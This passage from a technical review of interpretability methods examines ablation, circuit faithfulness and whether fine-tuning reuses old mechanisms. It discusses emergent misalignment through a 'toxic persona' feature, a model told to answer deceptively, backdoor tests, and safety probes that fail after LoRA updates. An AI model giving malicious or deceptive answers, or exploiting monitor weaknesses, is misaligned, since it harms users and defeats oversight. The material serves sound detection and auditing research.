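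Heads with the same attention pattern may not do the same job in different models, so the pattern can suggest which heads to test but can't replace the test. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) ablated heads in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B. In Pythia, removing the heads that looked like name movers improved task performance by 7 percentage points, while removing the previous-token heads reduced it by 82. In OLMo, removing the heads that looked like name movers reduced performance by 17 points, while removing the previous-token heads improved it by 6.

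### What to put in place of the ablated activation

Ablating a component means replacing its output with another value. Zero is the simplest choice, but later components may rely on the component's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they used the average output over reference prompts instead.

Mean ablation keeps whatever the reference prompts have in common, so the choice of prompts determines what it removes. If every reference prompt repeats a name, the average still carries the information that a name is repeated, so Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names. Similarly, if the deployment tag appears in every reference prompt in a backdoor test, mean ablation leaves the tag signal in place and the pathway looks unnecessary.

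Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different replacement values on one scale. They take two matched prompts, such as a true statement and a false one, on which a neuron has activations a and a′. With midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and contrast Δ = a′ − a, replacing the first activation with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 swaps in the other prompt's value. Suppose the neuron's activation is a = 6 on the original prompt and a′ = 4 on the other. Setting the neuron to zero is then a dose of 2 × 5 / (−2) = −5, which moves the activation three times as far as a swap would. Replacing it with a dataset average of 4.5 is a dose of −0.5. For a pair with activations of 5.1 and 4.9, the same average is a dose of −5 and zero is a dose of −50. Relative to the difference between the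 two prompts, the largest of these four changes moves the activation 34 times as far as the smallest, although the investigator thinks of all four as removing the neuron.

Researchers also choose, for example, whether to ablate nodes or edges, and at which token positions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. When Miller and colleagues varied the procedure, scores for the same circuit changed a great deal. A faithfulness score of 85% therefore means little unless the researchers also report how they ablated the rest of the model.

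### Running the pathway alone

The usual faithfulness check tests sufficiency by holding everything outside the circuit at its corrupted values. Another test gives the model the corrupted prompt and restores the normal activations inside the circuit. Miller and colleagues point out that when researchers restore whole nodes, the restored signal can also travel along edges outside the circuit. The first test is therefore stricter when done edge by edge.

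A circuit that passes may still contain more than one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed two unrelated tasks in equal parts and searched for a single circuit. One task was addition. The other was recalling which object was in which box. They scored faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to a corrupted prompt, G is the full model, C the circuit, and ∅ the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 matches the full model, and a circuit that does worse than no circuit scores below zero. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping 5% of the edges.

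| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two rows suggest that the model does the two tasks differently, yet the mixed circuit scores very well on faithfulness for both. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. It was mostly two circuits combined, which could not be seen from the faithfulness score. An investigator who assumes that harmful advice has a single pathway could easily merge a medical route and a financial one in the same way.

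Rai and colleagues suggest clustering the prompts before searching, according to which edges matter for each one. This separated the unrelated tasks cleanly. Within a single task, it worked in the clearest cases, but elsewhere it was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random.

### When other components make up for the missing one

Suppose a behaviour scores 4.0, and ablating one head lowers it to 3.6, so the head seems to account for 10% of the behaviour. When the investigator also ablates a set of backup heads, the score falls to 0.8, so the head and its backups together account for 80%. To interpret that figure, the investigator also has to ablate the backups alone. If that lowers the score to 3.8, the separate effects are 0.4 and 0.2, but the joint effect is 3.2. The remaining 2.6 is the part of the behaviour that either the head or the backups can produce without the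 other, so tests that ablate one component at a time would miss it.

This is called self-repair, and it happens in the name-tracking circuit of GPT-2 small. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name movers in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the score fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

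Self-repair also occurs outside this circuit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that whole attention layers compensated for one another, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might encourage redundancy. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect self-repair for many individual heads in later layers.

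The word "repair" suggests that the network notices the damage and responds, which is probably misleading. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the name-tracking circuit to two heads that normally push against the right name. With the name movers gone, those heads push less. Ahmad and colleagues propose a general rule for how much a downstream unit contributes when an upstream one receives dose λ:

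E(λ) = own + γλ

If *own* is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, the unit contributes −1.0 in the intact model, 0.5 when the upstream signal is removed, and 2.0 when the signal is reversed. The unit switches from opposing the answer to supporting it, even though its response to the signal doesn't change.

They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models, where one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right answer. Of 81 downstream units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the values at two further doses with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. In GPT-2 small's name-tracking circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven had negative slopes.

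Gong and colleagues report figures that fit this account quite well, although they call the backups dormant. The backups already contributed 0.57 with nothing removed, and their contribution grew as more name movers were removed. However, Ahmad and colleagues tested mainly one task at one answer position, and the rule holds only for doses between −1 and 1. Zero ablation often falls outside that range.

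### Finding the backups and testing completeness

Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating each candidate head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranking the heads by how much the effect grows. In the made-up case above, ablating the backups causes a drop of 0.2 with the head present and 2.8 (3.6 − 0.8) with it gone, so the effect grows by 2.6. Given one known backup and one other head, this ranking puts the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

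To test whether a circuit is complete, the investigator removes the name movers from both the full model and the isolated circuit, then compares how far the score falls in each. For a circuit without backups, the two falls differed by 0.47. Adding the eight top-ranked heads reduced the difference to 0.24, while adding eight random heads resulted in a difference of 0.50.

A small difference doesn't prove that the added heads are the right ones. Choosing the heads with the largest effects after the removal, whether or not those effects had grown, reduced the difference to 0.18, but knocking out that set disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text about three times as much. The search also needs a known primary set to start from, and when Gong and colleagues tried it on other mechanisms, its ranking agreed only weakly with measured repair.

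### Does the circuit belong to this task?

A pathway can be necessary for a behaviour because the model needs it for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks (addition, Boolean logic, name tracking, recalling colours from a passage, and easy and hard science questions) in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. For each of 1,000 prompts, they took the top 10% of components as that prompt's circuit, Cᵢ. The task's circuit, S, contains the components found in at least half of the prompt circuits.

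They then measured three things. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Necessity compares the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating random components of the same number and type:

necessity = (accuracy without random components − accuracy without S) / normal accuracy

If a model scores 90% normally, 80% without the random components, and 35% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (80 − 35)/90 = 50%. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. If those drops are 40 and 39 points, the gap is 1 point, so the circuit is barely specific to its task.

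They ran everything with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which changes how the gradients pass through the network. The table gives median reuse and the averages of the other two measures.

| Units and method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points |
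| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and whole layers were consistent from prompt to prompt, but ablating another task's circuit reduced performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, but they covered only about 4% of what the model used on any one prompt.

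The coarse circuits overlap mainly because they consist largely of MLP layers that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. In the two Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean logic and name tracking were identical. Even the components found for only one task of a pair were mostly no more specific to that task. Addition was the exception, as removing the components found only for addition eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

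SAE latents did not solve the problem. In Gemma 2 2B they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, although circuits built from them needed a tenth as many units. The name-tracking task may help explain why. Ablating the latents its prompts shared left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top latents made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that pick the name vary with the prompt.

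These results held when the ablation value changed. For circuits of heads and layers, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. So a comparison between circuits can be fairly robust even when the absolute scores are not. The choice of attribution method mattered far more. The two methods' coarse circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

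These results suggest that it will be hard to disable a new behaviour by cutting its pathway. Disabling whole layers will probably damage other abilities, and disabling only the neurons that recur across prompts may miss the ones that matter on the next prompt. The tests covered only small models and tasks with short answers. The parts of larger models may be more specialised.

### Necessity can change late in training

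Li and Subramani also measured circuits at ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, which trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Eight checkpoints came from the main stage and two from separate final stages, each of which added about 51 billion tokens of selected data while the learning rate fell. For name tracking they used a larger circuit, drawn from the top 30% of components. Its necessity was 50 to 70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage, but 9 to 13% after the final stages, each just over 1% as long as the main stage.

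It is hard to tell what changed inside the model, because necessity compares the effect of ablating the circuit with the effect of ablating random components. It can fall because the circuit matters less or because the random ablation does more harm. This model has only 272 components, and removing even a few at random does substantial harm. The prompts also came to share fewer components. In the smaller circuits drawn from the top 10%, the share of components that recurred in at least 95% of prompts fell to 7%, from 19 to 26% during most of the main stage. The computation may have spread over components that differ from prompt to prompt.

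An earlier study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), found more stability. Scores for how closely the name-tracking heads kept to their roles stayed mostly above 50% across Pythia checkpoints, and above 70% for the heads that do the final copying. The study measured roles rather than damage from ablation, and its models were trained differently, so both results can be right. The necessity test is therefore worth repeating on the final model, even if the last stage of training was short.

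### New prompts for the same task

A circuit that passes on held-out prompts from one template may fail on prompts from another. Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of item, and found a circuit for each variant. They then took 136 pairs of circuits and tested each circuit on the other's prompts. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts asking for the eighth.

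Prompts can also test the explanation of a circuit. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) adds sentences to the name-tracking prompts so that "Anna" appears three times and "Tom" twice. If the circuit works by suppressing the name repeated most often, it should answer "Tom". If it answers "Anna", the list of heads may be right, but the explanation of what they do needs revising.

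### Information that the model contains but may not use

Researchers often find a pathway's starting point with a probe, a simple classifier like the one that distinguished singular from plural using Pythia's activations. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses the information a probe detects in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and applied a truth probe to its activations. Given one true and one false statement, the probe ranked them correctly 98% of the time.

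In one experiment, researchers broke the activations into sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and ranked them in two ways: by how closely each feature matched a probe's direction, and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both lists. The researchers then removed different sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed. One set contained "shared" features, which ranked highly on longer versions of both lists.

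| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Chosen by direction and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features closest to the probe's direction changed the probe's output three times as much as the shared features did, but changed half as many answers. Selecting by direction alone ignores how strongly a feature fires, and the most effective set came from using both. The high-gradient features also did poorly, which is a good reason to check any gradient ranking with ablations.

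The difference was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing the shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%. Removing the shared features also didn't make the model honest. In one run, 86 of the 90 changes were from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Even removing the probe's whole direction changed only 18.1% of answers. These results come from one layer of one model, but they show that a nearly perfect probe can identify features with little influence on the answer.

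### Controls against false positives

Removing parts of a network inevitably does some damage, so every ablation needs a comparison with random components. These should match the ablated components in number and type, as in Li and Subramani's study, because one MLP layer does far more than one head. Matching the size of the set is often not enough. Tiwari and colleagues' random features barely affected the output, probably because most SAE features are inactive on any given token, so the shared set could easily have a larger effect. The features closest to the probe were a stricter control. Removing them took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared set, but changed fewer answers.

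Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and effect on the output. When they removed those sets instead of the name movers, the true backups ranked slightly worse than chance, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the name movers.

Random circuits are also a useful check on sufficiency, because a large enough piece of a network will do most tasks. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) found that the name-tracking circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the whole model. For two other published circuits, it reports a comparison with random circuits only 30% the size of the model.

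A circuit should always be tested on different prompts from those used to find it, because the search will have picked up some components by chance. Li and Subramani kept 200 prompts per task for testing. Rai and colleagues also resampled their test prompts to see how much faithfulness varied by chance, and counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall was larger than that variation.

The last control is to run the whole procedure on two models with no relevant difference, ideally two harmless fine-tuning runs that differ only in their seed. If the procedure yields 120 new edges for the suspect model and about 90 for harmless pairs, most of the 120 are probably noise. With 20 harmless pairs, a suspect model that was no different from the harmless ones would have the highest count about 1 time in 21. The control has to include every step, from choosing the prompts and the cut-off to naming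 the components, and whoever interprets the results should not know which pair includes the suspect model.

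## Telling a new mechanism from an old one put to new use

A pathway can pass every causal test in the fine-tuned model and still have existed before fine-tuning. If training reused an old mechanism, earlier research on the base model may already explain it, and a monitor built for the base model may still work. Training that seems to remove a behaviour may only disconnect its mechanism from the output, and a little more training, even on an unrelated subject, can reconnect it. Reverting to an earlier checkpoint removes a mechanism that fine-tuning built, but not one that already existed.

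### Patching from one model into the other

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, introduced a version of activation patching that keeps the prompt the same and changes the model. The investigator runs both models on one input, copies a component's activation from the first model into the same component of the second, and lets the second model finish. When patching into the base model, the share of the improvement that the patch carries over is

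(patched base − base) / (fine-tuned − base)

If the base model scores 66%, the fine-tuned model 82% and the patched base model 78%, the patch carries over 12 of the 16 points, or 75%.

A high share means the base model's later layers can already use the fine-tuned component's output. The reverse patch shows whether the fine-tuned model still works with the base model's activation. If it does, training did not need to change the component's output for that input.

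In the three-unit network from the beginning, C = ReLU(A + wB). On an input with q but not p, C is 0 in the base model and 1 in both fine-tuned models. Patching gives these values of C.

| Patch | Training changes w | Training changes A |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned A into base model | 0 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned B into base model | 0 | 0 |
| Base A into fine-tuned model | 1 | 0 |
| Base B into fine-tuned model | 1 | 1 |

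When training has changed A, patching A's activation from one model into the other transfers the behaviour, so A's response is new but C could already use it. When training has changed w, none of the patches changes the behaviour, even though ablating B in the fine-tuned model stops it. Together, these two results suggest that the change is in the link between B and C.

A failed patch in a real network is harder to interpret, because the two models may represent the same information along different directions. The investigator should check that the patched model still handles other inputs normally. A successful patch can also mislead, because a component's activation depends on everything before it, so the patch may carry over an improvement that training made several layers earlier.

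### Steering the base model and comparing neurons

Steering tests how a model's later layers respond to a direction. The investigator takes a direction that seems to control the new behaviour and adds it to the base model's activations. If the base model then shows the behaviour, its later layers could already produce it from that direction, and training has probably changed when the direction is active or how strongly. If the direction works only in the fine-tuned model, that model's later layers use it differently. The investigator should also try random directions of the same length, since adding a large enough vector in any direction will change what a model writes.

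The weights give a third comparison. In Llama and Qwen models, a neuron adds

SiLU(g·x) × (u·x) × d

to the residual stream, where x is the layer's input, g and u are the neuron's two sets of input weights, and d is the vector it writes. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, so the neuron adds almost nothing when g·x is far below zero. If d is the same in both models but g or u has turned, the neuron has an old effect with new triggers. If d has turned, the effect itself has changed. If all three are the same and the neuron still fires on new inputs, something upstream is different. For learned latents, Latent Scaling gives a comparable check on whether the base model already contained the direction.

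### Thin wrappers over old abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pre-trained small transformers on several tasks, including counting how often a, b or c occurred in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly one more time than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one.

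When only 1 in 1,000 of the counting examples in pre-training involved b, the models tended to rely on this shortcut. The researchers call the added step a wrapper, meaning a small transformation on top of an ability the model already has. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the models' ability to count a and made them worse at counting b. In most settings, a linear classifier could still recover the count of a from the fine-tuned model's activations.

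They then tried "reverse fine-tuning", which trains the model on the original task again. The models relearned to count a within 100 to 1,000 steps if b had been common in pre-training, and in about 3,000 steps if b had been rare. A comparison model that had learned to count b in pre-training, and had no old ability to count a, needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

The pruning result depended on fine-tuning with a low learning rate, a hundredth of the pre-training average. In a second set of models, whose weights the researchers had compiled from a hand-written program, attention moved away from the old letter only when the learning rate was higher and the shortcut was absent. Fine-tuning therefore produces a thin wrapper when the learning rate is low or a shortcut is available, but a higher learning rate can change more.

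The team also tested models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned six versions to stop including plot twists, but only two fell to the 12% twist rate of a control model that had never seen twists in pre-training, so those two are the fairest test of whether the ability was still there. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the two models included them in 56% and 44% of stories, compared with 31% for the control. By 3,000 steps, the control had caught up. The head start is real but modest, and the models tested were tiny.

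### A circuit that got better

Prakash and colleagues gave Llama-7B prompts listing seven objects in seven labelled boxes and asked what one box contained. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in the base model and tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions.

| Model | Further training | Full model's accuracy | Base model's circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
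| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored 0 to 1%, so the old circuit was still in use. In the two arithmetic models, it outperformed the entire original Llama.

The researchers patched activations between prompts with different boxes and objects to find out what the heads did. Two groups of heads carried the position of the right object in the list, and a later group used that position to fetch the object. These roles were the same in all four models. Llama performed as well as the fine-tuned models when it received the fetching heads' outputs from Goat or FLoat. Copying the outputs of the heads that carried the position also improved its performance a good deal.

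Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism. They have strong evidence that the mechanism survived, but weaker evidence about where it improved. The fetching heads come last and write the answer, so their outputs would carry over an improvement from anywhere earlier in the circuit. The researchers patched only from the fine-tuned models into the base model, and patching in the other direction would have helped narrow down where the improvement occurred. They also left every MLP layer in place when testing circuits, so they could have missed a new mechanism in those layers.

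Whether a circuit counts as the same can also depend on whether one compares its heads or their functions. When the researchers searched Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. The extra heads performed the same functions as the old ones, so the paper describes the change as enhancement. Someone comparing only lists of heads could fairly report that more than half of the circuit was new.

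### Old personas behind new misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million latents. They selected the 1,000 latents whose average activation on 44 test questions had risen most after fine-tuning, steered with each one, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment.

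The strongest of the ten, which the researchers call the toxic persona, fires on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreak prompts that tell a model to play a character. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The team limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

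The later layers of the original model could therefore already turn this direction into malicious answers, and fine-tuning made the direction more active. Wang and colleagues suggest that a bad character is more likely to write bad code, so training can reduce the loss by amplifying that character, which also strengthens its other habits. They got the same broad effect from reinforcement learning, where the only feedback was a score that rewarded bad answers. A score carries so little information that it would be unlikely to specify a new bad character from nothing.

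The team trained the SAE only on pre-training data, which favours this conclusion because the SAE could describe the change only in terms of features from that stage. If fine-tuning had created a new direction, that direction would have ended up in the reconstruction error or looked like a mixture of old latents. Steering the original model is good evidence that the toxic persona existed before fine-tuning, but it can't show that fine-tuning created nothing else.

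Another objection is that researchers usually find such directions by examining a model that is already misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this by extracting the persona directions before any misaligned model exists, and compares them with equally sized random sets of directions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the feature comparison to four open models. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. When they matched the features to a million web documents from an open pre-training corpus, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This is consistent with the features originating in pre-training, although the real test would be to pre-train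 a model without such stories.

None of this shows how the insecure code came to activate the persona. The new link may be very simple. Wang and colleagues cite Turner and colleagues, who used adapters as small as a single rank-1 change to one weight matrix. Such an adapter reads from one direction and writes to one other, so nearly all the machinery for misbehaving must already be in the model.

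The misalignment was also easy to undo. After just 35 steps of training on secure code, 0.1% of answers were misaligned, and after the same amount of training on good health advice, 0.5% were. But the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so it had lost the broad misalignment while keeping more of the original habit. If the persona belongs to the base model, training on other bad data could presumably bring it out again.

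### Neurons that keep their jobs

In their second November 2026 post, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model. The fine-tuned models had backdoors, emergent misalignment, or traits acquired through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. They conclude from their first case study that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pre-training.

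Shone and Dunlap think of a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. The neuron always writes along the same vector d, and the input determines how much of it to add. If the vectors keep their meaning, fine-tuning can produce unusual behaviour just by changing when they switch on. Shone and Dunlap also used this comparison to search the weights for the trained behaviour, and report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

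The same post finds that most of the unlearning methods it tests seem to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The neuron comparison used only model organisms, and a neuron can keep its function while its connections to other neurons change.

### Learning by deleting weights

The most surprising evidence that old parts can be enough comes from Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*. Their method, Deletion Tuning, leaves each pre-trained weight at its original value or sets it to zero. It considers only the gate weights, g in the neuron formula above. During training, each of these weights W has an adjustable number G beside it, and the model uses

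W × σ(αG)

where σ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. Training adjusts G and gradually increases α, so that every weight ends up either kept or deleted. In the main reinforcement learning experiments, this removed less than 0.05% of each model's weights.

| Model and test | Base | Deletion Tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, school maths | 1.2% | 54.4% | 60.5% |
| Llama 8B, school maths | 60.3% | 83.6% | 83.2% |
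| Qwen 7B, six maths tests | 40.2% | 52.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen 30B with experts, six maths tests | 49.4% | 58.5% | 58.4% |

The smaller models fell short of full fine-tuning, but the larger ones matched it. The choice of weights mattered. When the researchers deleted weights by a standard pruning score, without further training, even the best result was within 2.4 points of the base model. The Llama 1B result is probably less dramatic than it looks, since a score of 1% from an instruction-tuned model suggests trouble with the answer format as well as the maths.

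Deleting a weight can still create a new route. Suppose C = ReLU(A + B − D), and D is active whenever B is. On an input with B but not A, C is ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0. If training deletes the weight from D, C becomes 1. Training has added no parts and given no weight a new non-zero value, but B now affects the output on inputs where it had no effect before.

The change is also not small by every measure. In the Llama 8B model, it removed roughly 3 to 4 million weights. The compressed record of which weights were removed takes up 8.4 megabytes, so the selection can hold a good deal of learned information.

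Lu and colleagues argue that the models gained new abilities. With 128 attempts per problem, the base Llama 8B solved 95.3% of the school maths problems and the tuned model solved 99.6%. For Qwen 7B, the figures were 74.0% and 80.1%. But a model with a 0.5% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 128 attempts about 53% of the time, so the base models may have had a small chance of solving some of the problems that only the tuned models solved.

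Deletion may not work the same way as ordinary fine-tuning. The paper finds that the two methods' weight changes have a similar overall geometry, but it doesn't trace the circuits. It suggests comparing the deletions for different tasks to locate what training changed.

### An old signal with a new effect

New structure is most likely to form where the base model lacks the behaviour. In the study of arithmetic circuits, Pythia-1.4B failed most of the problems before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the connections in its circuits changed faster than the components. Backtracking, when a reasoning model abandons a line of thought and tries another, is a clearer example of what a new connection might do.

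Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained from it. They had the reasoning model write answers and GPT-4o mark where it backtracked. They then ran both models on this text and averaged each model's layer-10 activations from about 13 to 8 tokens before each backtrack. From this they subtracted the model's average over comparable positions in all the text, which gave one direction per model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

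Adding either direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding either to the base model did not. The base model's direction did not directly promote words such as "wait" when the researchers passed it through the output matrix. It increased backtracking more than several controls did, including random noise, though noise also had some effect.

The toxic persona worked in the original model, but this direction depended on something that reasoning training had added downstream. This fits the adapter study of a different model pair, where Hu and colleagues found new features that promote hesitation and get much of their input from the base model's computation.

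What the direction represents is less clear. It is active in much of the text, including where no backtracking follows, and backtracking can happen without it. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals that act together. They took the base model's activations from text the reasoning model had written, so the signal may be a response to something in that text and may never appear when the base model generates its own answers.

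### Do the two sides disagree?

Ward and colleagues describe their result as repurposing. Someone tracing edges could also correctly describe it as a new connection. Most of the other findings can likewise be split into an old part and a new part.

| Case | What the base model had | What training seems to have added |
|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | An ability to count another letter | A small correction |
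| Tracking objects | A working circuit | Stronger signals and more heads |
| Emergent misalignment | A toxic persona and the means to express it | A route from ordinary questions to the persona |
| Backtracking | A direction active beforehand | A route from that direction to "wait" |
| Arithmetic in Pythia | A consistent but mostly wrong response | Changed connections, mainly in the middle layers |

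Researchers disagree mainly about how much training adds, and the answer depends partly on the task. Llama-7B already answered 66% of the box questions correctly, compared with 14% for guessing, so fine-tuning had a working circuit to improve. Pythia started with much less ability in arithmetic. Jain and colleagues saw the effect within a single experiment, where models trained to count b in pre-training built on that ability, while those that had barely seen the task were more likely to use the shortcut. An investigator should therefore measure how well the base model does the task, over many attempts and with the answer format explained, before interpreting a new circuit.

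The method also affects whether a mechanism looks new. An SAE trained on pre-training data can only find old features, and a list of top-ranked edges will change somewhat even if every component keeps the same function. Patching and steering in both models give better evidence than either, because they test whether the old and new parts can work together.

Much of the evidence for reuse comes from conditions that favour it. Jain and colleagues used small artificial models, Prakash and colleagues studied one task in models with 7 billion weights, and Ward and colleagues studied a single pair of models with 8 billion. GPT-4o is far larger, but its fine-tuning was brief and narrow, and Wang and colleagues warn that longer training might change the representations too much for an ordinary SAE. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* showed that narrow training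 can also leave conspicuous biases that broad chat training doesn't. Training on a few thousand similar examples is unlikely to produce an elaborate new mechanism if an old one is enough. The evidence from Deletion Tuning is closer to normal practice because it comes from reinforcement learning on models of up to 30 billion weights, but it covers only accuracy and weights, and the pathways are still unknown.

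## What fails when a network's internals reorganise

To decide whether a mechanism is new, researchers often examine the fine-tuned model with a tool fitted to the base model, such as a probe or an SAE. This works only if the tool still measures the same thing. Even when the architecture stays the same, training can make the tool unreliable by moving functions to other directions or components. The problem is worse when the architecture or the way the model generates text also changes, because some parts of the old model may have no counterpart in the new one.

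### How an old probe goes wrong

A linear probe takes the dot product of an activation h and a fixed vector w, and flags the input if the result exceeds a threshold. Suppose harmful requests add (1, 0) to the base model's activations. A probe with w = (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.7 then gives a harmful request a score of 1 and flags it.

| What training does | A harmful request now adds | Score | What would fix the probe |
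|---|---|---|---|
| Rotates the direction by 60° | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | A new w |
| Halves all the activations | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | A threshold of 0.35 |

The alarm fails with the same score in both cases, but the repairs differ. The rotation halves the signal along w but leaves everything else along w as large as before, so the probe also gets worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The halving doesn't change how well the probe ranks requests.

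SAEs have these problems too. Like the SAE in the toxic persona study, they can also leave a new direction in the reconstruction error or describe it as a mixture of old latents. If they describe it as a mixture, an investigator may conclude that the old features changed.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often probes fail after a model is updated. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations and requests that call for a refusal, then updated the models without changing the probes. Duan scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The 2,520 tests covered six layers and five versions of each probe.

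| Update | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (storing weights less precisely) | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of tests, while refusal probes had them in only 8%, even though some of the updates specifically trained refusal. AUC understates the practical damage. For the high-stakes probes, the median AUC fell by 0.014, but the share of true cases they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by about 12 percentage points.

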